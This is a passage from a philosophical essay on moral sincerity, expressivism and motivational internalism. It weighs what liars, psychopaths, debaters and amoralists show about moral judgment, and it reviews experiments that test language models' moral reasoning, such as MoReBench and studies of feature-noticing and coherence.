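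A perfect lie detector could raise this to 90 percent but no higher, because it only detects what speakers believe about themselves.

A speaker can also be neither sincere nor insincere. Eriksson discusses Richard Moran's example of a student who, asked about the causes of the American Civil War, repeats the lecturer's account without believing it. The student isn't trying to mislead the teacher about his beliefs, since both take the question to be about the lectures. An inmate may think of a moral questionnaire in the same way. Researchers could then establish that he isn't lying without knowing whether he was giving his own opinion.

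### Which state does a moral statement express?

To apply the sincerity condition to "that was wrong," we need to know which mental state the words express. If they express a belief, a weakly sincere speaker believes that she has that belief, and if they express disapproval, she believes that she disapproves.

Speakers can also be mistaken about what their words express. Eriksson imagines that Elvis has offended Priscilla and feels shame but no regret. Elvis says "Sorry," which conventionally expresses regret, because he thinks it expresses shame. He seems sincere. To allow for such cases, Michael Ridge proposed that a speech act is sincere if the speaker believes she has the mental state she thinks it expresses. By this standard, a newcomer to English who thinks "wrong" means "illegal" can sincerely call the customer's act wrong when she has only a legal opinion about it. So an honest speaker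 who knows her own mind may still lack the judgment her words normally express.

*A problem for expressivism* (Jackson and Pettit 1998) uses the connection between sincerity and self-knowledge to argue against expressivism. Expressivists want to distinguish their view from subjectivism, which holds that "that was wrong" reports the speaker's disapproval, just as "I disapprove of that" does. Such a report is true if she disapproves and false if she doesn't. The expressivists Jackson and Pettit have in mind hold that moral statements express disapproval without reporting it, and so are neither true nor false.

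Jackson and Pettit begin with John Locke's point that words are voluntary signs, which people use by explicit or tacit agreement. People can't agree to use a word for something they can't identify. If someone proposes to call a certain shape "Fred" but won't let you see the shape, you have nothing to agree to. So if English speakers use "wrong" to express disapproval, they must be able to recognize disapproval in themselves, and they use the word sincerely only when they believe they disapprove. Jackson and Pettit conclude that a sentence calling something wrong is true when the speaker disapproves of it and false when she doesn't. The sentence then reports her disapproval, so expressivism becomes subjectivism.

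"Boo" and "hurrah" look like counterexamples, since people use them to express attitudes without saying anything true or false. Jackson and Pettit reply that this is possible only because the conventions for such exclamations are loose. Expressivists can't say that the conventions for moral words are loose, because they think these words are precise enough for discussing the attitudes in question. Jackson and Pettit also argue that commands, another possible counterexample, do have truth conditions. "Shut the door" amounts to "I command that the door be shut," which is true if the speaker is commanding it.

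The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* records two objections. The first is that the argument seems to leave out the difference between expressing an attitude and stating that one has it. The second is that even if a sincere moral statement expresses the speaker's belief that she has the attitude, that belief and the sentence can be true under different conditions. Someone who sincerely says that snow is white presumably believes that she believes it, but her sentence is about snow and would still be true if she stopped believing it.

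Jackson and Pettit agree that "snow is white" expresses a belief, but they deny that the comparison helps expressivists. The sentence expresses the belief by reporting what the speaker believes, namely that snow is white. If moral statements worked the same way, "giving to charity is right" would report what the speaker approves of, which is something like people giving to charity, and the sentence plainly doesn't mean that.

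Ridge, who reviewed Jackson and Pettit's paper (Ridge 1999), later gave an account of sincerity that offers expressivists another reply. On Searle's account, the state a speaker needs in order to be sincere is the state her words express. So if she has to believe that she disapproves, her words express that belief, as Jackson and Pettit's argument requires. On Ridge's account, every sincere speech act, including saying "thanks" or "snow is white," requires a belief about one's own mind, so we can't use this requirement to identify the state the words express. This reply seems to me to block the argument from sincerity, though it doesn't explain how moral words came to express disapproval. It also means that sincerity ensures only that the speaker believes she disapproves, so a listener has less evidence that she does.

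### "Murder is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it"

Expressivists usually answer the charge of subjectivism by comparing moral statements with ordinary descriptive ones. "Madison is in Wisconsin" expresses the speaker's belief without stating that she has it, and they say "murder is wrong" expresses her disapproval in the same way. Woods, following Mark Schroeder, calls this the parity thesis.

Woods points out that the thesis makes a prediction. If the relation is the same, a speaker who denies the disapproval should sound as absurd as one who denies the belief. He compares sentences like these:

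- "Go Red Sox! I don't support the Red Sox."
- "Murder is wrong, but I don't believe it is wrong."
- "Murder is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it."

Woods finds the Red Sox example incoherent, so the effect doesn't depend on asserting a belief. He also finds it incoherent to say that murder is wrong while denying that one believes it. But he finds nothing defective in the sentence about disapproval. We wouldn't trust the speaker with our children, but we would understand what he said. Woods concludes that the parity thesis is false.

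In *Expressivism and Moore's Paradox*, a reply to Woods, Toppinen (2014) agrees that this sentence is easier to make sense of, but explains this differently. He points out that people often use "wrong" in the inverted-commas sense, or something close to it, without endorsing the standards they describe, and a listener can hear Woods's sentence that way. Toppinen therefore has the speaker say that murder is wrong in a sense that implies weighty reasons not to do it. If the speaker then adds that he is in no way against murder, the incoherence comes back.

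Woods had anticipated an objection of this kind, noting that "delicious" can also describe other people's tastes, yet "Broccoli is delicious, but I don't like it" sounds bad without a special context. Toppinen answers that such readings come to mind less readily for "delicious" than for "wrong." In *Expressivism Worth the Name*, Woods replies that "wrong" isn't ambiguous, so its moral and nonmoral uses must be sufficiently alike.

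Both philosophers relied largely on their own sense of what sounds odd. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023), in *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, tested other people's judgments in four online studies. Native English speakers each read 16 sentences and said whether each one made sense. Half of the sentences were about the speaker ("Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it") and half were about someone else ("Murder is wrong but Bill doesn't disapprove of it"). If denying one's own disapproval is odd, people should accept fewer of the sentences with "I." To keep participants' moral opinions from determining the results, the researchers used four topics: murder, volunteering, eating meat and an unspecified act ("what she did").

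| Study | Comparison | Recruited | Analyzed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | "wrong" and "common," both with "think" | 80 | 49 |
| 1 | "think" and "disapprove," both with "wrong" | 80 | 48 |
| 2 | As in Study 1, adding "under any circumstance" | 100 | 53 |
| 3 | As in Study 1, adding "that's my opinion" | 60 | 54 |

The preliminary study found no reliable difference between "Murder is wrong but I don't think that it is wrong" and "Murder is common but I don't think that it is common." Moore's paradox therefore seems to arise for moral statements much as it does for others.

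In the three main studies, participants accepted fewer sentences about the speaker than about other people, both with "think" and with "disapprove." The gap was reliably smaller with "disapprove." So denying one's own disapproval is somewhat odd, contrary to what Woods's examples suggest, but less odd than denying one's own belief. Whether this refutes the parity thesis depends on how strictly one reads "exactly the same way."

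By a rough estimate from the reported coefficients, a typical participant would accept a sentence like "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" about 54 percent of the time in Study 1, 18 percent in Study 2 and 15 percent in Study 3. The gap between "I" and "Bill" did not reliably change in Study 2, so the fall there may only mean that "under any circumstance" made all the sentences harder to accept. The gap was reliably larger in Study 3 than in Study 1. This fits Toppinen's explanation, since "that's my opinion" makes it hard to hear "wrong" as describing someone else's standards.

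The way Soria-Ruiz and Franzén selected participants complicates both findings. In the main studies, they excluded anyone who accepted more than half of the "think" sentences about the speaker or rejected more than half of those about other people. Participants therefore had to show some sensitivity to Moore's paradox, but they didn't have to find the "disapprove" sentences odd. This could make the "think" gap look larger than the "disapprove" gap even if the two kinds of sentence were equally odd.

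The rule is also lenient. With four sentences of each type, someone clicking at random would pass about 47 percent of the time. The rule removed 40 percent of the recruits in Study 1 and 47 percent in Study 2, so a fair number of careless participants may have got through. In Study 3 it removed only 10 percent, and the interaction remained, which suggests the difference between "think" and "disapprove" is real. The effect of "that's my opinion" is less certain, because the participants in Study 3 may just have been paying more attention.

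### What odd sentences can show about minds

Even a clear result would leave room for disagreement about what moral judgments are. In everyday English, disapproving of something can just mean thinking it is bad. If participants understood the word that way, they were noticing a conflict between two opinions, which a cognitivist would expect. Woods raises a similar worry about the more technical attitudes that expressivists propose, such as subscribing to a standard that rules out murder, which is hard to distinguish from believing that murder is wrong.

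An externalist can explain the results too. Nearly everyone who calls murder wrong also disapproves of it, so listeners are surprised when a speaker calls it wrong but says he doesn't disapprove. They would be surprised even if the connection were very common but not necessary.

A sentence can be odd to say and still describe something possible. "It's raining, but I don't believe it" is absurd to say, but people often don't believe it's raining when it is. Similarly, someone could judge murder wrong without disapproving of it, even if she would sound strange saying so. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén point out that the oddness disappears after "if," as in a sentence that begins "If murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it."

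The experiments do support the claim that listeners expect a speaker who calls an act wrong to disapprove of it. Listeners may reasonably hold her to that. But a liar creates the same expectation, and anyone who knows the language well can avoid Moore-paradoxical sentences. Consistent speech of this kind is therefore weak evidence that the speaker disapproves.

### The practiced liar

At the parole hearing, the offender says that what he did was wrong. If the board knew that he was strongly sincere, it would know that he had made that moral judgment, but it can observe only how sincere he seems.

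People often trust remarks that seem unrehearsed, and a spontaneous remark is often a good sign of what someone thinks, since the speaker has had no time to adjust it. Eriksson discusses Bernard Williams's suggestion that sincerity, at its most basic, is openness or a lack of inhibition. But Eriksson adds that compulsive liars may spontaneously assert things they don't believe, and an offender who has told his story many times can sound just as natural.

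The offender may not even need to lie. Eriksson retells a story about Saint Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where Athanasius was. He said "Not far away" and rowed past them. The offender could likewise tell the board that any decent person would condemn what he did. He may well believe this, and the board may infer that he condemns it himself.

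Catching him in a lie wouldn't settle the matter either. Like Sara, he might claim an attitude that he thinks he lacks but actually has. Unnsteinsson (2023), in *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, goes further and argues that unconscious states can determine what a speaker expresses, and even whether he is sincere.

In *Psychopathy*, Ayob and Thornton (2014) think that apologies are more revealing than verdicts. They argue that to apologize sincerely, a person must be capable of remorse and feel it on most occasions when he apologizes, though not every time. They define psychopathy partly by an inability to feel remorse, so they conclude that psychopathic people cannot apologize sincerely, and that this reveals a serious impairment in their capacity for moral judgment.

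This follows fairly directly for someone who thinks that moral understanding consists in feeling. Ayob and Thornton also want to persuade cognitivists, so they ask what a person has to recognize to apologize. In their example, Alex punches Ben in a rage, and Ben's nose bleeds. Chris, a bystander, feels for Ben but has nothing to apologize for. To apologize, Alex has to recognize that Ben is suffering and that he himself caused it. He also has to understand what follows from an apology, for example that he may owe Ben restitution.

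They then argue that this recognition cannot be separated from remorse. Suppose another man, also called Elvis, comes in and kicks Ben in the face to find out what kicking someone feels like. Elvis knows that Ben is in pain and that he caused it, but he feels no remorse. According to Ayob and Thornton, his lack of remorse is itself a failure to recognize the nature of the situation. In their view, he is blind to a moral fact, so he can't make the judgment that a sincere apology involves.

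An externalist would reject this last step. Elvis might be able to say that he hurt Ben deliberately, that he had no excuse, and that he owes Ben an apology and should pay his dentist's bill. It is hard to name a fact that he has missed. Ayob and Thornton reply that it seems counterintuitive for someone to recognize that he owes an apology while being incapable of remorse. But philosophers who find the amoralist conceivable don't share that intuition, because an amoralist is someone who knows what she ought to do and doesn't care. A person whose emotions have gone flat after years of illness may also know that she owes her sister an apology.

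The argument is also hard to apply to a particular offender. A high psychopathy score doesn't establish that he is incapable of remorse. If the board relies on his apology instead, it has to decide whether his remorse is real, and he can fake remorse. Ayob and Thornton themselves warn against relying on interviews with psychopathic people, who they say can be charming when they want to be and don't much care about telling the truth.

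Even if they are right about apologies, their conclusion covers only some moral judgments. A person apologizes for what he has done, but most moral statements are about other people. The shopper who says the customer was wrong to keep the money feels no remorse about it and has no reason to. An offender who could never sincerely apologize for his own crimes might still judge, as she does, that the customer should have given the money back.

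## What skill in moral reasoning adds

An offender who has learned that people call theft "wrong" may have little to say when asked why. A speaker who can explain and defend her verdict gives a listener more evidence that she makes moral judgments. Explaining and defending a verdict takes several skills. In the case of the customer who left with fifty dollars too much in change, she has to notice what matters, such as that the cashier may have to cover the shortfall, and ignore what doesn't, such as the time of day. She has to weigh competing considerations, because the customer may be poor and the store rich. She has to apply principles to facts they don't mention, since "don't profit from other people's mistakes" doesn't refer to change. She has to be consistent and not excuse in herself what she condemned in him. If someone objects that the store overcharges everybody, she has to answer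 the objection and not just repeat her verdict.

A person can have some of these skills without the others. A judge, for example, may be good at applying a rule to facts a clerk has selected but bad at selecting the facts himself.

### The case for the criterion

A speaker can memorize verdicts for some cases, but not for every case. If a situation has 20 features that can each be present or absent, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible combinations, and an examiner can ask several follow-up questions about each. A speaker who handles unfamiliar combinations well must have grasped something more general than a list of verdicts.

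Examining a speaker's reasons can also reveal a defect that isn't visible in the verdicts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare moral verdicts with answers in arithmetic. A system could perfectly predict how people answer mathematical questions, including mistakes such as assuming that division always makes a number smaller, without understanding any mathematics. An examiner who asked it for a proof would probably discover that it lacked this understanding.

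Rationalists have a further reason to favor the criterion, because they hold that moral judgment is an exercise of practical reason, the capacity to work out what to do and act accordingly. In Immanuel Kant's version, a person tests a plan by asking whether she could will that everybody act on it. If judging an act wrong consists in reasoning of this kind, a person who reasons this way about her own conduct is already making a moral judgment, rather than just showing a sign of one.

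Psychopathy looks like a problem for this view. In 2002 the philosopher Shaun Nichols argued that psychopaths have a defective grasp of morality but intact reasoning, so moral judgment must depend on emotion. Heidi Maibom answered in *Moral Unreason* (2005) that psychopaths' practical reason is impaired. They focus so narrowly on a goal that they miss signs that they should stop, and they often fail to take the steps their own plans require. Someone who can't reliably fit means to ends will also have trouble applying Kant's test, which involves working out what would happen to her plan if everyone adopted it.

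Jeanette Kennett reached a similar conclusion in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) by comparing autistic and psychopathic people. Some autistic people find it hard to tell what others are feeling, yet they care deeply about doing the right thing and work out what that is by explicit reasoning. Psychopathic people are often good at reading others but seem indifferent to reasons, including reasons concerning their own future. Kennett inferred that moral agency depends on taking reasons seriously and not on empathy.

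There is only limited experimental evidence for such an impairment. In a card game that Joseph Newman and colleagues reported in 1987, psychopathic prisoners kept playing for too long as their chance of winning steadily fell. They did much better when the experimenters made them wait a few seconds between cards with their earlier results in view. Because a short pause can correct the problem, it looks more like a habit of attention than an inability to reason. Many gamblers have the same problem and are still assumed to make moral judgments. Marshall and colleagues' meta-analysis also found no reliable link between psychopathy and unusual answers on moral reasoning questionnaires.

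Maibom and Kennett could reply that the questionnaires ask people to rank reasons, whereas the impairment appears in how psychopathic people run their lives. That seems fair, but it takes away some of the criterion's rationalist support. If the reasoning that matters is the kind a person uses to govern her own conduct, a listener can't confirm that she has it by hearing her argue well.

### Arguing from premises one rejects

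People can reason skillfully toward moral conclusions they don't accept. An anthropologist may learn a community's moral code so well that its members consult her about difficult cases. A defense lawyer may make the best moral case for a client whose conduct disgusts him. School debaters often argue whichever side a coin toss assigns them.

A short argument, adapted from one that the philosopher Peter Geach published in 1965, shows how this is possible:

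1. Keeping the extra change is wrong.
2. If keeping the extra change is wrong, then getting your little brother to keep it is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to keep it is wrong.

The argument is valid, which means that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Keeping the change may or may not be wrong, and getting your brother to keep it may or may not be wrong, so there are four combinations. Premise 1 excludes the two in which keeping the change isn't wrong. Premise 2 excludes the one in which keeping the change is wrong but getting your brother to keep it isn't. In the remaining combination both are wrong, so the conclusion is true.

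None of this requires anyone to believe premise 1. A person can accept premise 2 without calling anything wrong, as in Roskies's example about slavery. Even a man who sees nothing wrong with keeping the change can accept it, because he only has to believe that involving his brother doesn't make a wrong act acceptable. He can also argue in the other direction, that because there is nothing wrong with getting his brother to keep the money, there is nothing wrong with keeping it himself. He and the shopper then both accept premise 2 and reason equally well, but reach opposite verdicts.

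Validity limits how much he can doubt the conclusion, but only loosely. Suppose he is 99 percent sure of premise 2 and 10 percent sure of premise 1. His doubt about the conclusion must not exceed the sum of his doubts about the premises, which is 1 percent plus 90 percent, or 91 percent. He must therefore give the conclusion a probability of at least 9 percent, which still allows him to think it is very probably false.

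Geach used such examples against expressivism. If "wrong" expresses disapproval in premise 1 but not in premise 2, expressivists have to explain how it can mean the same thing in both, as it must for the argument to be valid. Expressivists have offered several explanations. They and their critics agree that people can use the word in reasoning without condemning anything.

Professional ethicists can argue this way for conclusions assigned to them. Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues checked *MoReBench* (2025), their test of moral reasoning, by having six experts write out their reasoning about 30 dilemmas, with each text defending a conclusion chosen at random. Five other experts then argued for the opposite conclusions. Graded against the same criteria, where 1 is perfect, the best texts in the first group averaged 0.53 and those in the second 0.55, a difference that was not statistically reliable.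 Unless every expert happened to agree with the conclusions they were assigned, some argued well for conclusions they rejected.

Debaters and ethicists all make moral judgments of their own, and probably couldn't have learned to argue about morality otherwise. So when a debater argues brilliantly that the customer did wrong, her skill is strong evidence that she makes some moral judgments, but much weaker evidence that she judges the customer to have done wrong. A language model may have learned to argue in some other way, so it is uncertain whether a model with the same skill makes any moral judgments at all.

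### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

People may also be able to make moral judgments they can't defend. In an unpublished but widely cited study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told students about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who sleep together once while on vacation. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterward. Most of the students said it was wrong. An interviewer then challenged their reasons, answering concerns about birth defects by pointing to the contraception and concerns about emotional damage by pointing out that there had been none. Many students gave up one reason after another but still said it was wrong, and some said they couldn't explain why.

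The researchers called this moral dumbfounding. It was less common when the students discussed Heinz, a man who has to decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Haidt concluded that moral verdicts usually come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterward.

Critics doubted that the students had run out of reasons. Daniel Jacobson argued in 2012 that the siblings took a serious risk, and that a good outcome doesn't justify taking it. Most people would say the same about a drunk driver who gets home safely. Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) asked participants whether they believed the story, and many didn't accept that the siblings would come to no harm. Once the researchers set aside people with such reasons, hardly anyone still counted as dumbfounded. Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2020) replied that many participants who cited harm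 as a reason didn't apply that principle consistently elsewhere, so for some of them their appeal to harm may have been a rationalization.

Dumbfounding may therefore be rarer than Haidt thought. But a few clear cases, which need not involve incest, are enough to show that people can make judgments they cannot defend. Fluent speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. Similarly, the three-year-olds who do well on the moral/conventional task must be sensitive to something that distinguishes hitting from talking in class, but few could state a principle or defend it against an adult. If moral judgment requires reason at all, it more plausibly requires this kind of sensitivity than skill in argument.

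### Facsimile reasoning in language models

Language models can produce moral arguments in any quantity, so researchers have had to ask how the models produce them. In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. According to a co-author's university in the UAB Reporter (2026), a model performs well if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and is competent only if it bases them on morally relevant considerations.

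A model might perform well by reproducing patterns from its training text. Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling this apart from moral reasoning the facsimile problem, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* explains. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a different problem, that the process behind an answer may not resemble the reasoning in the answer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a model that imitates the surface of moral reasoning but lacks stable underlying commitments. However, a speaker can lack commitments and still reason. The debater does work out what follows from her premises, though she isn't committed to them. So a test showing that a model reasons, and doesn't merely repeat patterns, would not show whether it accepts what it argues for.

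Haas and colleagues recommend testing models with questions that aren't in their training data and whose details an examiner can vary. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. A competent model should change its answer when the examiner adds the party, but not when the examiner moves the lie from Monday to Tuesday.

Models have often failed to ignore irrelevant details. Haas and colleagues cite models that gave one answer to a question when writing a brief reply and the opposite answer when picking from a list. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that even relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change the responses. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't hold up.

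These results show that a single answer is a poor measure of what a model can do, but they don't show that the model can't reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that can't reply in the format a test requires may still show the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to different continuations. Similarly, a person who misreads an answer sheet still has her moral views.

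*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated models' moral competence. In all but one, models had to give verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. Only 33 required justifications, 23 tested whether models could identify or weigh relevant features, and 3 tested whether they could tell when they needed more information. In nearly all the papers, the people who wrote the cases had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Until recently, then, most of this research tested whether models match human verdicts and gave little evidence of whether they can reason their way to them.

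### Noticing what matters

Kilov and colleagues tested the separate skills. In their first experiment, six models and 22 members of the public responded to 12 vignettes from earlier research. For each vignette, respondents listed the relevant features, weighted them, explained why each mattered, drew a conclusion and named any further information that would help. The researchers kept the best public response to each vignette, and 590 raters compared responses in pairs.

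From these comparisons, the researchers estimated a strength β for each model, with the public's strength set at zero. The probability that a rater prefers the model's response to the public's is then

1 / (1 + e^(−β)).

GPT-4o had a β of 0.33 for noticing relevant features, so raters would prefer it about 58 percent of the time. No model did reliably worse than the public on any of the five skills. But the models may have seen the vignettes in training. One vignette, the story of Heinz and the drug, has been in psychology textbooks for decades.

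The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. It also added responses from professional philosophers. Converted into probabilities, the results for noticing relevant features look like this:

| Model | Preferred to the public, published vignettes | Preferred to the public, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no reliable difference |
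| o1 | 56% | no reliable difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no reliable difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |

The models no longer did better than the public, and three of them did worse. They still did about as well as the public at explaining why features mattered and at drawing conclusions. The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the tasks, which suggests either that philosophical training doesn't help with them or that the raters couldn't recognize when it did. The experiment both added irrelevant details and removed familiar cases, so we can't tell which change lowered the models' performance.

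Lazar describes a later experiment in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* His group generated more than 4,000 cases, kept 1,000, and asked newer models to list the morally relevant features of each. The researchers then added only distractions, such as irrelevant details or a surrounding chat, and asked again. Leading models picked out much the same features as before, but a very small model became completely confused.

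Lazar says that noticing relevant features in written cases "basically seems solved" on this test, though he concedes that the test may not be hard enough to separate good models from better ones. The test also compares each model's answers with its earlier answers, so a feature that a model overlooked both times wouldn't count against it.

A model that identifies the morally relevant features of a case may still not base its verdict on them. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a study in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases. This is compatible with Lazar's result, because a model could list the same features with and without the emotional context and still give different verdicts.

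### Grading models against philosophers

*MoReBench* is the largest attempt to grade the reasoning itself. It contains 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria for judging responses to them, written by 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. Almost 39 percent of the criteria concern noticing relevant considerations. The rest concern whether the reasoning is clear and logical and whether the advice is helpful and harmless. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (badly damages a response) to 3 (essential). A response that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones scores 100, and one that does the reverse scores 0. Another language model grades the responses.

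The best models of 2025 scored about 60 to 75, and Chiu and colleagues concluded that leading models still fell short. But the experts who argued for assigned conclusions averaged 0.53 and 0.55, apparently equivalent to 53 and 55 on the same scale. The comparison is rough because the experts' texts were only about 500 words long and covered 30 cases, but it suggests that the criteria are hard for anyone to satisfy.

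In June 2026 Zhu and Lazar argued that *MoReBench* had underestimated the models. The philosophers had written lists of grading criteria, while the models had written essays, so Zhu and Lazar gave the models the philosophers' task. They then measured how much of each philosopher's list appeared in the model's list, using 100 cases:

| Model | Philosopher's points in the model's list | Score for the model's essay |
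|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The last four models are small, and two of them beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at listing considerations, but their essays were much worse. Listing therefore seems to measure how much a model knows about what people find morally relevant. A long list will include many of a philosopher's points without showing which matter most. Zhu and Lazar make a similar distinction between having moral knowledge and organizing it into a good answer.

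They also found that 5,043 of the 11,450 published criteria were too specific by *MoReBench*'s own standards. Some combined several demands. After GPT-5.4 rewrote them and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, although the models' responses had not changed.

This weakens the case for pessimism, since models had lost marks for failing to meet badly written criteria, but it is less convincing as evidence of skill. More general criteria are easier to meet, and language models rewrote the criteria on which language models then did better. Two small models both met 3,780 of the 4,581 positive criteria that had changed. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method can't properly test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning before it, and they leave open whether models reach their verdicts for the right sort of reasons.

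### Whether the verdicts fit together

A speaker who makes up reasons as she goes may sound convincing about one case, but she will find it harder to keep her answers consistent across many. José Luiz Nunes and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 one questionnaire about which values matter in general and another about concrete violations. Within each questionnaire, both models answered about as consistently as people do. But their answers about general values often conflicted with their answers about concrete violations.

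Both models are long outdated, and the newer evidence comes from a different kind of test, so it doesn't directly show whether that gap has closed. Lazar and two coauthors built 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing something clearly better than the one before. A ladder might run from saving one life to saving a million. Models put the statements in the expected order about 97 percent of the time. The researchers then asked the models to choose between each statement and each of 30 unrelated ones, repeating each choice 20 times. If a model ranks saving a thousand lives above saving a hundred, it should choose the thousand over any alternative at least as often as it chooses the hundred.

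The best models scored between 70 and 80 percent. A base model, which hasn't been further trained to act as an assistant, scored 10 percent. (Lazar describes the score as the share of cases that violate the expected pattern, but he treats higher scores as better, so he presumably means the share that fit it.) Some of the remaining departures from the pattern may be due to chance, because a model with a 50 percent chance of choosing an option can easily choose it 6 or 14 times out of 20.

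Lazar cares about coherence because current models can easily produce ad hoc justifications for any side of a problem. If a model's answers have to fit together, he argues, we can be more confident that its justifications match what drives it. Coherence would also make the model easier to predict. But the anthropologist is coherent too, because she always answers from the same code, and she would be just as coherent if she thought the code was mistaken.

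Persistent questioning has a similar limit. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* proposes to challenge each step in a model's argument with questions suited to that type of argument, on the theory that imitated reasoning should break down under them. This would catch a model that has learned only the conclusions and a few supporting phrases. But a model trained on a great deal of moral philosophy has also been trained on the objections and the replies to them, so it may pass by reproducing those replies. Even a speaker who passes by real reasoning may, like a lawyer prepared for cross-examination, be defending a position they don't hold.

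### From understanding to endorsement

A speaker who reasons well about unfamiliar cases understands the word "wrong," at least in the sense that she knows what counts for and against applying it and what follows if it applies. The anthropologist seems to understand the code, since the people who live by it come to her for advice. There is good reason to think that recent models have part of this understanding. Given a written description of a case, they can identify most of the considerations that philosophers name, but they are less reliable at weighting those considerations consistently across cases.

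To find out whether a speaker endorses a premise, we have to look at what she does with it after the argument is over. Suppose a debater spends an hour arguing that nobody should profit from another person's mistake, and that evening she finds that her bank has accidentally credited her with five hundred dollars. She doesn't have to reconcile keeping the money with her argument, because she only adopted the premise for the debate. The shopper, who made the same argument speaking for herself, would have a problem if the bank made this error with her. She could report the error, look for a difference between the bank and the cashier, or decide that her principle was too strict. Any of these responses would suggest that she really held the principle.

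Someone skilled in moral reasoning might agree that it would be wrong to keep some money, but keep it and feel no reluctance. Her lack of reluctance wouldn't make her reasoning any worse, but some philosophers would deny that she had judged anything to be wrong.

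## Whether a moral judgment must motivate

The amoralist agrees that keeping the money is wrong but doesn't care. She differs from a weak-willed person, who feels some pull toward giving the money back but yields to a stronger desire, and from someone who dismisses talk of right and wrong as nonsense. If amoralists are possible, a person can judge an act wrong and be wholly indifferent to it. If not, anyone wholly indifferent to whether an act is wrong hasn't judged it wrong, however well they argue.

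Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues note in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* that we are likely to doubt the sincerity of someone who affirms a moral judgment but shows no matching motivation. A colleague who agrees that eating meat is wrong and then happily orders a steak invites this doubt. But externalists can share it, since they accept that people who judge an act wrong are usually reluctant to do it.

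### The case for the amoralist

The best-known argument that amoralists are possible comes from David Brink's *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). It runs roughly as follows:

1. We can conceive of a person who judges an act wrong and has no motivation to avoid it.
2. If moral judgments necessarily involved motivation, we could not conceive of such a person.
3. So moral judgments do not necessarily involve motivation.

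Brink supports the first premise by pointing to people who ask why they should be moral. They seem to accept that morality requires something of them and to want a reason to care about it. If internalism were true, anyone who really accepted the requirement would already care to some extent, so the question would make little sense from someone who didn't care at all. Brink thinks the question makes sense even then and deserves an answer.

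The weak point is that people can seem to conceive of impossible things. A child may think she can conceive of a largest prime number until she sees the proof that there isn't one. The amoralist could likewise seem coherent only until someone describes her in detail.

Sigrún Svavarsdóttir gave a detailed example in 1999. In it, Virginia has risked her social position to help a stranger who faces political persecution. She meets Patrick, who could help another such stranger at no apparent risk but hasn't tried. She appeals to his compassion, and he says he has no inclination to concern himself with strangers. When she tells him he has a moral obligation to help, he readily agrees, but says he can't be bothered. She points out how little it would inconvenience him. He answers that the inconvenience isn't the issue, and he later shows no regret.

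Virginia could explain Patrick's behavior in several ways. He may have agreed only to end the conversation. He may have meant that people like Virginia would call helping an obligation. He may feel slightly motivated to help but hide it. Or he may not care, even though he judges that he ought to help. Each explanation fits everything she has seen, and Svavarsdóttir argues that anyone who wants to rule out the last one in advance needs to give an argument.

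Internalists can accept this burden. We can rule out "he is a married bachelor" without investigating anyone, because a bachelor is by definition unmarried. Internalists need a comparable reason for ruling out the last explanation of Patrick, and it can't just be that he doesn't seem to mean what he says.

### Using other people's words

Internalists can redescribe Patrick using an idea from R. M. Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952). Patrick may be using "obligation" in what Hare called the inverted-commas sense, so that when he agrees that he has an obligation to help, he means only that helping is what people call an obligation.

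The account predicts that an amoralist's verdicts will follow other people's, since she is only reporting what they think. Brink replies that an amoralist need not be reporting conventional opinion. She may argue, with arguments no one around her has heard, that they are all mistaken about meat, and still eat steak every night. It is hard to say whose opinion she is reporting. An internalist could answer that she is reporting what other people would think if they applied their own standards consistently. That may be right in some cases, but if an internalist always has such an answer ready, no amoralist could count as evidence against the view. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Motivational Internalism*, a review of a collection of essays, reports a similar complaint from the philosopher Nick Zangwill, who compares explaining amoralists away to a freshman's insistence that everyone is selfish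 deep down.

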